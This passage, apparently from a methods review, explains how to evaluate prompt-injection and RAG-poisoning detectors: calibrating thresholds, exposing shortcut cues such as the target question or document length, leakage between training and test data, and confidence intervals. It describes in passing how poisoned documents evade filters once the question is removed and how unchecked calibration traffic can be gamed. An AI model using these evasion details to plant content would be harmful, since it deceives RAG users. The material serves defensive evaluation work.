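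They attribute the rise to the number of windows rather than the change of source. That can't be the whole explanation, because web pages from the C4 collection had an FPR of 17.7% with about 40 windows each, while Enron emails had 5.8% with about 38. Length does affect other systems, though. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that when a safety filter reads long texts in chunks, its FPR rises steadily with the number of chunks.

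To limit the FPR for whole documents to α, an operator can solve the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

For a 5% limit and 398 windows, p is 0.013%, or about one false alarm in 7,800 clean windows. Estimating a rate this low from windows requires a lot of text, and the calculation still assumes that the windows are independent. A simpler method is to group clean documents by length and set a threshold for each group from the scores of whole documents. Each group needs its own calibration set, so with five groups the minimum for a 1% limit rises from 299 documents to about 1,500.

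### What recalibration repairs and what it costs

Resetting the threshold on clean documents from the new source brings the FPR back to about the intended level. It can't improve how the detector ranks documents, so a detector that had been raising too many false alarms will also catch fewer attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the Dolly thresholds with ToxicChat ones, the linear probe's average TPR on Llama-2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. With the Dolly threshold, GradSafe had reached 75.4% only by flagging about 30% of harmless prompts from real users.

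Recalibration raises the TPR when the old threshold was too strict. In one experiment by Kumar and Sahaym, changing the length of the poisoned documents caused their detector to miss 98.3% of them. Resetting the threshold using the scores of clean documents reduced the miss rate to 75.0% and raised the FPR by 1.47 percentage points. Resetting it barely helped after a further change to the documents left the detector unable to rank poisoned documents above clean ones.

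Some false alarms remain at any practical threshold. Shire and Kim found such false alarms on harmless prompts with security vocabulary, which often receive injection scores close to certainty.

Another option is to change the data from which the detector computes its scores. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA, then recalibrated to a 5% FPR. On Llama-3, the TPR on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same references with ordinary malicious prompts left the TPR on SAA at 0.2%, so the gain came from the SAA style. On Mistral, adding the SAA-style prompts lowered the TPR on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the detector on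 the old ones.

To recalibrate the threshold, the operator has to collect recent documents, check that they are clean and repeat the process when the traffic changes. If the operator calibrates on unchecked live traffic, an attacker could submit many suspicious documents in advance to push the threshold up.

### What to report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the source of the calibration data, the realised FPR on traffic like that in deployment, and the TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR limit. For MTK on Llama-2, such a report would list a calibration set of about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, a nominal FPR of 5%, and a realised FPR of 5.4% on 500 other ToxicChat prompts. The TPR would range from 3.4% for Zulu to 96.3% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. The 57.0% average over the twelve families is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can choose the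 family. If a detector scores windows, the report should also give the realised FPR for each range of document lengths.

A detector's actual FPR can exceed its nominal FPR even when the calibration and test documents come from the same database. Kumar and Sahaym reimplemented DRS, a detector that flags documents whose embeddings differ from clean ones in directions where clean embeddings hardly vary. They set the nominal FPR to 1%, but the actual FPR averaged 10.3% over their four collections. They had calibrated the detector on the top 50 search results for each of 20 questions and tested it on the top ten for each of 40 others. This difference may have contributed to the gap, since higher-ranked documents resemble the question more closely. A RAG filter's calibration set should therefore contain documents that the retriever returned at the ranks the filter will screen.

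## How the test documents can make a detector look good

A detector with a well-chosen threshold and a steady FPR can still do well because of how the evaluator chose the test documents. An ROC curve shows how well a score separates the poisoned documents from the clean ones in that particular test, and any difference between the two groups can produce the separation. If the poisoned documents happen to be shorter, a detector that responds to length can produce as good a curve as one that recognises an attack.

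Suppose the four poisoned documents in the ten-document example have 38, 40, 44 and 150 words, and the six clean ones have 60, 90, 120, 160, 200 and 300. A program that ranks shorter documents as more suspicious would place the three shortest poisoned documents above all six clean ones, and the fourth above three of them. It would order 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875, the same as the example detector's. On these documents, the detector's AUROC would be no evidence that it measures anything beyond length.

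### Baselines that use one feature

The word counter is a one-feature baseline. It takes almost no compute, and it shows how much of a detector's result the evaluator could have gotten without the detector. For a feature that is either present or absent, the earlier formula for yes-or-no detectors gives the baseline's area. If every poisoned document has the feature and 2% of clean ones do, the area is (1 + 1 − 0.02)/2, or 0.99.

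Research on membership inference shows why a detector should be compared with a baseline that ignores the model. Researchers testing whether an attack could identify a large model's training texts often had no held-out sample, so they assembled the sets of training and non-training texts afterwards. One such collection, WikiMIA, took its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the others from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the training texts at a 5% FPR. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports better results at the same FPR without using the model. Checking whether the latest date in each text was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

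They beat the best published result on all eight collections, though sometimes only just. One of the eight, LAION-MI, was designed to avoid the problem by using texts that were hard to tell apart on average. A search for telltale strings still found 8.9% of the training items at a 1% FPR, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. Two sets of texts can therefore look alike on average and still differ in their most unusual members, which matter most at a low FPR.

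*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar check. It repeats its test, with the same data sets and labels, on a second model that never trained on the suspected data. Only the amount by which the first run's accuracy exceeds the second's counts as a sign of training.

### The question inside the poisoned document

Kumar and Sahaym looked for such differences in tests of RAG defences. Their October 2026 preprint describes a set of poisoned documents with two numbers, neither of which requires running a detector:

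- Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents.

For the PoisonedRAG attack on their four collections, the numbers were:

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap |
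|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal contracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Containment is 1.00 everywhere because the attack's released code puts the target question at the front of every document. The released archive, however, stores only the text after the question. Two teams can therefore report testing the same attack but use different documents, with a containment of 1.00 for one team and 0.00 for the other.

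Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations. In 8 of them, the poisoned documents contained the question. In another 5, the poisoned documents had a different cue, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of these 5, the poisoned documents had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones exactly 100, so counting words gives an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations had neither kind of cue, and Kumar and Sahaym couldn't determine how the documents in the remaining 6 were made. The earlier count of 12 evaluations that omit the FPR is slightly uncertain. The survey's table marks ten as reporting none, so the other two must come from three borderline entries, one of which is a defence that isn't a detector.

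To measure the effect of the question, they deleted it from the front of the attack's original documents for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened documents for their target questions, compared with 99% of the originals.

The deletion did the most harm to RAGuard, a filter that Cheng and colleagues present in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). (It is unrelated to the two-layer RAGuard defence described earlier.) The filter flags a document if its perplexity is unusual or if it resembles the question more closely than almost any clean document does. A document that opens with the question is an especially easy case for the second test. Kumar and Sahaym's results for their own version of RAGuard, two other detectors and two baselines were:

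| Detector | AUROC with question | Miss rate with question | AUROC without | Miss rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 0.953 | 19.1% | 0.758 | 76.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 100% | 0.729 | 100% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 1.000 | 1.5% | 0.990 | 11.8% |
| Baseline: contains the question | 1.000 | 0% | 0.718 | 88.2% |
| Baseline: word count | 0.806 | 100% | 0.864 | 100% |

RAGuard's FPR stayed between 6% and 7%. A different threshold would not have fixed the problem, because its miss rate at a 5% FPR also rose, from 21.6% to 79.6%.

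With the question in place, the baseline that looks for it had an FPR of 2.5% and did better than RAGuard on both kinds of error. Without the question, RAGuard's AUROC was lower than the word counter's. But the word counter would be useless as a filter here. The shortest texts in this database are clean, so it missed every poisoned document even at a 5% FPR.

A filter that looks for the question does find real poisoned documents when the attacker runs the released code unchanged. But most of the documents are still retrieved without the question in them, so an attacker can leave it out. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the filter would detect attacks built in another way.

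Deleting the question from the poisoned documents made less difference to TrustRAG and RAGDefender, two filters that look for groups of similar documents. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of both on five clean and five poisoned documents per question. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned documents when they contained the question and 98.0% when they didn't. For RAGDefender, the figures were 88.4% and 83.0%. Both filters rely on the similarity among the five poisoned documents for each question, and deleting the question doesn't remove that similarity.

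A filter with a high removal rate can also leave the language model without any documents to use. When the filters received only the top five search results, all five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the poisoned documents, but it passed no documents to the language model for 84 of the 100 questions.

### Changing the length without changing the content

Deleting the question is a matched control, which changes one property of the poisoned documents and keeps everything else the same. Length is harder to control. In the medical collection, the poisoned documents had a median of 42 words and were shorter than nearly all the clean ones, so word count alone separated the two groups almost perfectly. Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned documents to match the clean ones in length.

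Padding with real medical sentences changes the content as well as the length. Perplexity, for instance, is based on an average over all the words, so a long stretch of ordinary prose makes the whole document look more ordinary. They therefore repeated the test with a placebo, the same sentences with their words shuffled, which has the same length and vocabulary but no coherent content. The miss rates at each detector's own threshold were:

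| Detector | No padding | Real sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| TrustRAG's first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Baseline: word count | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Perplexity and RAGuard missed documents because the padding was fluent. Without the version with shuffled words, an evaluator would have concluded that the two detectors depend on length. Shuffled padding isn't neutral for them either, because jumbled words raise perplexity and make a document easier to catch. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that padding can't fairly test the effect of length on detectors of this type, and they withdrew a claim about perplexity from an earlier draft.

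Their own scorer did depend on length, because it had learned to treat long documents as safe. With shuffled padding, its AUROC was still 0.953 (by coincidence, the same as RAGuard's with the question in place), but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at the threshold in use. Most of those misses were due to the threshold, since one set for a 5% FPR would have missed 32.1%. When they retrained the scorer without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6%. A different type of classifier, trained on the same inputs with length included, missed none, so not every detector that uses length fails this way.

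The cue that matters depends on the collection. Deleting the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points on the medical documents and 42.1 points on the financial ones. Matching the lengths raised it by 98.3 points on the medical documents and 1.4 points on the financial ones. An evaluator who ran only one of these controls on one collection could easily conclude that the detector relies on the content.

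A control can also create a new cue. Kumar and Sahaym had cut the legal contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words. Padding made the poisoned documents longer than that, and the word counter's AUROC fell to about 0.02. Length still separated poisoned from clean documents almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction.

The edited documents also have to work as attacks. When Kumar and Sahaym both removed the question and matched the lengths on the medical collection, the scorer's AUROC dropped to 0.503, no better than chance. But the retriever returned only 18% of those documents for their target questions. The filter never received the other 82%, so they did not evade it. A report on such a control should give the share of documents that the retriever still returns and confirm that the false claim is intact.

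### When different thresholds give the same decisions

A strong cue can make it impossible to compare rules for choosing a threshold. Kumar and Sahaym applied three rules to their scorer: the default of 0.5, Elkan's threshold, and Elkan's threshold adjusted for the past reliability of each document's source. They had 26 test conditions, each a combination of a collection, an attack and possibly a control. In 12 of them, the three rules produced the same decision on every document.

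The rules agree because the scores are extreme. If every poisoned document scores 0.999 and every clean one 0.001, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions as one of 0.048, the value of Elkan's threshold in the earlier example. On the unmodified medical documents, no score fell between the default threshold and Elkan's. A test with no scores between the thresholds cannot show that one rule is better than another.

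Two of the 12 conditions are uninformative simply because a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, so Elkan's threshold is 0.5 anyway. (The paper's text gives the number of these conditions as five, but its table shows two.) In another condition, the medical collection with both cues removed, the scorer missed every poisoned document under all three rules, so extreme scores are not evidence of correct ones.

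The threshold rule did matter where the scores were more spread out. On the legal documents with matched lengths, switching from 0.5 to Elkan's threshold reduced the estimated harm from 4,195 to 2,585 units per 1,000 questions, where one unit is the harm of one false alarm.

Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting how many distinct scores a detector produced. This doesn't seem to be enough, because in their data the scorer gave 397 distinct scores on the unmodified medical documents and the rules still agreed on every document. The share of scores between the thresholds being compared is more informative.

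### How far these results reach

The study is a preprint with only 40 evaluation questions per condition. Seven of the defences are published methods that Kumar and Sahaym programmed themselves, although they also ran the original code for two. Reprogramming a method can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, their version of DRS blocked most clean documents at a nominal FPR of 1% because they had fitted it to 199 documents with 384-dimensional embeddings. They have since corrected it.

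They also generated most of the poisoned documents from published templates, and these documents may be easier to detect than the originals. The perplexity detector missed 6.2% of their medical documents but all of the original PoisonedRAG documents for Natural Questions.

The two-number profile has the weakest support. Kumar and Sahaym propose it as a way to predict which collections will produce near-perfect results, but they have only four collections. For individual combinations of collection, attack and detector, it predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases, which is little better than chance. The profile can warn that a cue exists, but it doesn't show whether a given detector uses the cue. Deleting the question gives much better evidence, because it compares the same detector on the attack's own documents before and after a single change.

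### Detectors that recognise the source

An evaluator can name and remove cues such as length and wording, but a detector may also learn the general style of each source, which is harder to describe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 published data sets into a collection of 105,000 prompts and other inputs. Several data sets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, such as business emails from the company Enron. A classifier trained on such a mixture can learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless, without learning anything about attacks. The data sets were easy to tell apart, as a classifier trained to identify them from a language model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time.

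Fomin then compared two ways of dividing the data. In ordinary cross-validation, he split all the texts at random into five parts, trained a detector on four and tested it on the fifth, so every data set appeared in both training and testing. The detector, a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 0.996. When he held out one whole data set at a time and trained on the rest, the AUROC was 0.912. On three other language models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

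The effect on decisions was larger for some sources. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when the training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none.

The second method may exaggerate the drop in AUROC, because it pools scores from a different classifier for each held-out data set. Suppose one classifier gives a clean text 0.1 and an attack 0.3, while another gives a clean text 0.5 and an attack 0.9. Each ranks its own pair correctly, but in the pooled scores the first attack falls below the second clean text, so the AUROC is 3/4 instead of 1. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which also holds out whole data sets, compares the attacks in each set with a shared pool of harmless prompts. With the unmodified prompts, its AUROCs on a Llama model ranged from 0.800 to 0.983, depending on the data set. According to the paper, offsets between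 the classifiers' scores still affect these values, so it relies on the differences between methods instead.

Shortcuts may not account for the whole drop, because a new data set may contain new kinds of attack that are harder to detect for legitimate reasons. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on the data set, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and he doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

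Evaluators should split the data by source, keeping all documents from one website, text generator or attack program on the same side. Kumar and Sahaym split theirs by target question, which is not enough because a detector could still learn the style of the program that wrote all the poisoned documents.

### Overlap with a detector's training data

An evaluator who downloads a trained detector doesn't control its training data, which may include the test documents. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a survey of mistakes in research on language models and security, found leakage between training and test data in more than 20% of the papers it reviewed. Liu examined this problem in his October 2026 comparison of fifteen prompt injection detectors.

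The comparison needed tool outputs with reliable labels. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu executed those calls without any language model or attack and recorded 339 clean outputs. He then inserted an attack wherever the simulated environment allowed one and repeated the calls. He labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version.

His first attempt had searched the outputs for the exact text of the attack. But AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as clean. Any detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

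Liu ran the same kind of replay on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and added BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. The share of injections that five of the detectors caught at a 1% FPR was:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
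| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Liu compared the rankings of all fifteen detectors using Kendall's τ, the share of detector pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ was 0.01, because the two tests put 53 of the 105 pairs in the same order and 52 in opposite orders. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Rankings by FPR were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent simulations.

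The AgentDojo figures are less reliable than they look. The main test used three attacks on 339 outputs, so it had 1,017 outputs in total, of which 432 were injected and 585 were clean. An output counted as clean only if it was identical to the original, so the 585 are 195 outputs counted three times. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows a detector to flag only one of the 195. These outputs, which include short confirmations, may also differ from the injected ones in more than the absence of an attack. Adding the clean versions of the injected outputs would make the two groups more comparable. PIGuard's poor result doesn't depend on the choice of clean outputs alone, because it also raised many false alarms on the full set of 339.

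PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check it for overlap with BIPIA. It contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none from the test half. Leaving the training half out of the evaluation lowered PIGuard's TPR only from 97.9% to 95.1%. Removing exact copies was not enough, because the remaining attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email and table.

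PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unlike the training data. But with only nine attacks from outside the training data, the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

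Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent simulations, supports the same explanation. Liu searched five public sources of its training data and found no text from any of the three tests, but the sources did contain documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. He concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. That is plausible, but he could examine public training data for only these two detectors. His searches also find only exact copies, so they can't rule out overlap.

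Like all results on a fixed set of attacks, these detection rates are upper bounds on what the detectors would achieve against attackers who adapt to them.

### Realistic clean text

The clean test documents need to be chosen as carefully as the poisoned ones. ProtectAI v2, another detector in Liu's comparison, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of clean AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of clean τ-bench outputs. A test that used only web pages as its clean documents would have made the detector look safe for an agent like the one in τ-bench, where it flags most clean outputs.

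Formatting accounts for some of these false alarms. AgentDojo's outputs are lists of labelled fields. When Liu removed the labels and kept only the values, PIGuard's FPR in the main AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its TPR hardly changed. Even so, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% FPR. An evaluator who compares formatted clean records with attacks in plain prose, or the reverse, partly measures how the detector responds to formatting.

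Realistic clean text for testing a RAG filter includes documents that share features with known attacks. A help page may contain a user's question word for word, and a news agency's report may appear with small changes on a dozen websites. *GuardRAG*, which removes suspicious clusters of similar documents, acknowledges that closely related clean documents can look like coordinated poisoning. If each fact appears only once in the clean test documents, the evaluation can't show how often this false alarm would occur in use.

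## How uncertain a result from a small test set is

Even if an evaluator removes every cue and chooses realistic clean text, the test set is only a sample of the documents the detector could be run on. Another sample from the same sources would give a different AUROC, TPR and FPR. How much they differ depends mainly on the number of independent documents, which can be much smaller than the total number in the test set.

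### Testing an AUROC against chance

The example detector ranked 21 of its 24 pairs correctly. A worthless detector would put the ten documents in random order, so all 210 ways of placing four poisoned documents among ten positions would be equally likely. To find the chance of doing at least this well, we count the orders with at most three wrong pairs. One order has no wrong pairs, one has one, two have two, and three have three. These 7 orders out of 210 give a one-sided p-value of 0.033.

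This is a permutation test. The two-sided version also counts the 7 orders with at most three correct pairs, because an AUROC of 0.125 or less would be just as surprising. This doubles the p-value to 0.067. An evaluator can use the one-sided value if they decided before the test that high scores mean poisoned, but needs the two-sided value if they would have reversed the scores after seeing a low AUROC. The customary cut-off of 0.05 lies between the two values, so whether the result on these ten documents is significant depends on which one applies.

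In the earlier calculation, the detector's four flags at a threshold of 0.6 gave a p-value of 0.12. The AUROC gives a smaller p-value because it uses the whole ranking. But even a perfect ranking of these ten documents can't produce a one-sided p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005.

The labels of 40 poisoned and 60 clean documents can be arranged in more than 10²⁸ ways, too many to test them all. Software therefore shuffles the labels at random, typically a thousand times or more, and counts how often the shuffled labels give an area under the ROC curve at least as large as the observed one.

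### The standard error of an AUROC

The standard error measures how much the AUROC typically varies between test sets of the same size. We need it, rather than the p-value, to estimate how far the detector's true AUROC might be from 0.875.

The calculation starts with a placement value for each document. For a poisoned document, this is the share of clean documents that score below it. For a clean document, it is the share of poisoned documents that score above it.

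| Document | Score | Placement value |
|---|---|---|
| poisoned | 0.95 | 6/6 |
| poisoned | 0.90 | 6/6 |
| poisoned | 0.70 | 5/6 |
| poisoned | 0.40 | 4/6 |
| clean | 0.80 | 2/4 |
| clean | 0.50 | 3/4 |
| clean (four documents) | 0.30 to 0.05 | 4/4 each |

The average placement value is 0.875 in both classes, which is the AUROC. If the placement values within a class differ a lot, replacing a few documents of that class could change the AUROC a lot. With m poisoned and n clean documents, the variance of the AUROC is approximately

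(variance of the poisoned placement values)/m + (variance of the clean placement values)/n.

Each variance is the sum of squared deviations from 0.875, divided by one less than the number of documents. For the poisoned documents it is 0.0764/3 = 0.0255, and for the clean ones 0.2188/5 = 0.0438. The variance of the AUROC is then 0.0255/4 + 0.0438/6 = 0.0137. The standard error is the square root of that variance, 0.117.

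DeLong and colleagues published this method in 1988, and the software package by Robin and colleagues uses it to compute its intervals. The formula leaves out a small term of the exact variance. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, found that the omission made no practical difference in simulated tests with 100 to 300 subjects. They also stress that the method applies only to a fixed model tested on data that was not used to train it. It measures how much the result varies with the choice of test documents, but doesn't include the additional variation from retraining the detector with another seed.

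### Why the usual interval runs past 1

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, it runs from 0.65 to 1.10, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

The interval is symmetric, but a good detector's AUROCs over many small test sets would cluster just below 1, with a long tail of lower values. Some software cuts off the upper limit at 1, but the lower limit is still too high. In the example, 0.5 is 3.2 standard errors below 0.875, so a normal calculation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.001, when the exact value is 0.067. The AUROC of a detector no better than chance varies more than a good detector's, with a standard error of 0.195 on ten documents, so it reaches 0.875 more often than the interval suggests.

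Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated 10,000 test sets for each of several settings. With a true AUROC of 0.9 and 40 subjects, the symmetric interval contained the true value only 89% of the time.

The logit scale gives better intervals. We convert the AUROC to ln[AUROC/(1 − AUROC)], which can take any value, compute a symmetric interval there and convert its ends back:

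logit(AUROC) ± 1.96 × standard error / [AUROC × (1 − AUROC)]

On the logit scale, the example's AUROC is ln 7 = 1.946, with a standard error of 0.117/0.109 = 1.07. The interval is −0.15 to 4.04, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.98. It now includes 0.5, which agrees with the two-sided permutation test.

In simulations by Kottas and colleagues, the logit interval contained the true value 95–96% of the time when the two classes were the same size and their scores varied equally. Its coverage fell to a median of 89% when the positive cases' scores varied less than the negative cases', and it also fell when they varied more. When an evaluator pools several kinds of attack, the poisoned documents' scores may well vary more than the clean documents', so even this interval can be too narrow.

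### When the separation is perfect

If every poisoned document scores above every clean one, every placement value is 1 and the standard error is zero. The symmetric interval shrinks to a single point, and the logit-based interval can't be computed because the logit of 1 is undefined.

A bootstrap doesn't help. It draws new test sets with replacement from the documents in the test set and recomputes the AUROC on each. The resampled documents are all copies, so every poisoned one still scores above every clean one. Each resample therefore has an AUROC of 1, and the interval has zero width. Resampling can't produce a low-scoring poisoned document if the test set contained none, however common such documents are in practice. Even with the original ten documents, about 21% of resamples would rank every pair correctly, so the bootstrap interval's upper limit would be exactly 1.

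Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, faced this problem with a blood test that perfectly separated 28 patients with septic shock from 25 healthy people. Those groups form 700 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they involve only 53 people. Treating them as independent would give an interval for the AUROC from 0.995 to 1. Kolev and colleagues instead counted the 25 pairs that can be formed without using anyone twice. If the true AUROC were A, the chance of ranking all 25 correctly would be A²⁵, which falls to 5% at A = 0.887. They report this value as a one-sided lower bound.

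For four poisoned and six clean documents in perfect order, the same method uses four pairs and gives a lower bound of 0.47. The method is very cautious because it ignores most of the comparisons. A permutation test on the same ranking gives a p-value of 0.005, which is good evidence that the detector is better than chance.

Kottas and colleagues offer a simpler interval, with a correction that keeps its lower limit below 1 when the measured AUROC is 1. The limit is then 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the total number of documents. For the 53 people in the sepsis study it would be 0.991, almost as overconfident as the interval from 700 pairs. Kottas and colleagues simulated true AUROCs only up to about 0.9, so their simulations don't support using the interval on a perfect result.

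### How many documents an AUROC needs

Placement values are available only after the test. To plan one, an evaluator can use a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, which needs only the expected AUROC, A, and the numbers of poisoned and clean documents, m and n:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ is the chance that two random poisoned documents both score above the same random clean one. Q₂ is the chance that one random poisoned document scores above two random clean ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

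Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 50 documents in each class, the standard error is 0.032, so the interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.96. With 500 in each class, the standard error is 0.010 and the interval would run from 0.88 to 0.92, about a third as wide.

The formula also shows that enlarging only one class does little to reduce the standard error. With 50 poisoned and 5,000 clean documents, it is 0.029, barely lower than with 50 of each. The extra clean documents are still essential for measuring a low FPR.

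The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, but they seem to work well on real data. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method on forty data sets from drug discovery and finds close agreement. The two largest differences were on data sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. For the ten-document example, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.129 instead of 0.117.

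### Intervals for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate

The TPR and the FPR come from different documents, so each has its own sample size. The usual normal interval for a rate p measured on n documents uses a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. It fails near 0 and 1 for the same reason as the interval for the AUROC, and it has no width at all when the detector makes no errors. Four 95% intervals for two results show the problem:

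| Method | 3 of 4 poisoned documents flagged | 0 of 100 clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33% to 117% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 19% to 99% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Wilson | 30% to 95% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Bayesian | 28% to 95% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The exact method excludes a possible true rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. Wilson's method is an approximation that calculates the standard error from each possible true rate, whereas the normal interval calculates it from the observed rate. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the test results.

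A one-sided bound is enough when the only concern is how high the FPR might be. If the true FPR were x, the chance of no false alarms in 100 independent clean documents would be (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at x = 2.95%. An evaluator who saw none can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 3%. For a larger set of n clean documents with no false alarms, the bound is roughly 3/n.

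To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 clean documents and no false alarms, as when setting a threshold. A detector with an FPR of 1% would pass that test with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. If the test allows one false alarm, the evaluator needs 473 documents, and if it allows two, 628. The evaluator has to fix the number of documents in advance. Someone who plans for 299, sees a false alarm and continues to 473 gives the detector two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

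Even a good detector will often fail such a short test. With a true FPR of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 299 clean documents. An evaluator who expects an FPR close to the claimed limit needs many more documents than the minimum.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals of this kind for evaluations of language models. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal interval for large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with true accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as intended. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the exact method, whose intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

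The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, and it is larger when the true rate is close to zero, as a useful detector's FPR is. At a true FPR of 1%, 37% of test sets with 100 clean documents would contain no false alarms. The normal interval would then be 0% to 0%, which excludes the true value, so its coverage at that FPR is about 63%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work well with thousands of independent questions. But they argue that the alternatives are about as easy to compute and no worse on large samples, so nobody has to decide whether a sample is large enough. For F1, they again found bootstrap intervals too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

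### Documents that come in groups

These calculations all assume that documents are independent, but poisoned documents usually come in clusters, such as all the passages an attacker wrote for one target question. If a detector catches one passage in a cluster, it will probably catch the others too, so the others add less information than passages for new questions would.

The within-cluster correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if passages for the same question are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 if the detector always catches or misses all of them together. With N passages in clusters of k, the number of independent passages that would carry the same information is

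N / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Suppose a test has 40 questions with five poisoned passages each, the number that PoisonedRAG inserts, and ρ is 0.5. The 200 passages then carry as much information as 200/3, or about 67, independent ones. If the detector catches 80% of them, the standard error of the TPR is 4.9 percentage points. Treating all 200 passages as independent would give 2.8.

Writing more passages for the same questions hardly helps. Twenty per question would give 800 passages, equivalent to 76 independent ones, and the equivalent number could not exceed 80 however many passages were written. For a filter that removes whole groups of similar documents, ρ may be close to 1, and the 200 passages would then be equivalent to little more than 40 independent ones.

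Clean documents can have the same problem. Liu's 585 clean outputs, for example, were really 195. If a detector raised no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its FPR would be 1.5%, whereas using 585 documents in the calculation would give 0.5%.

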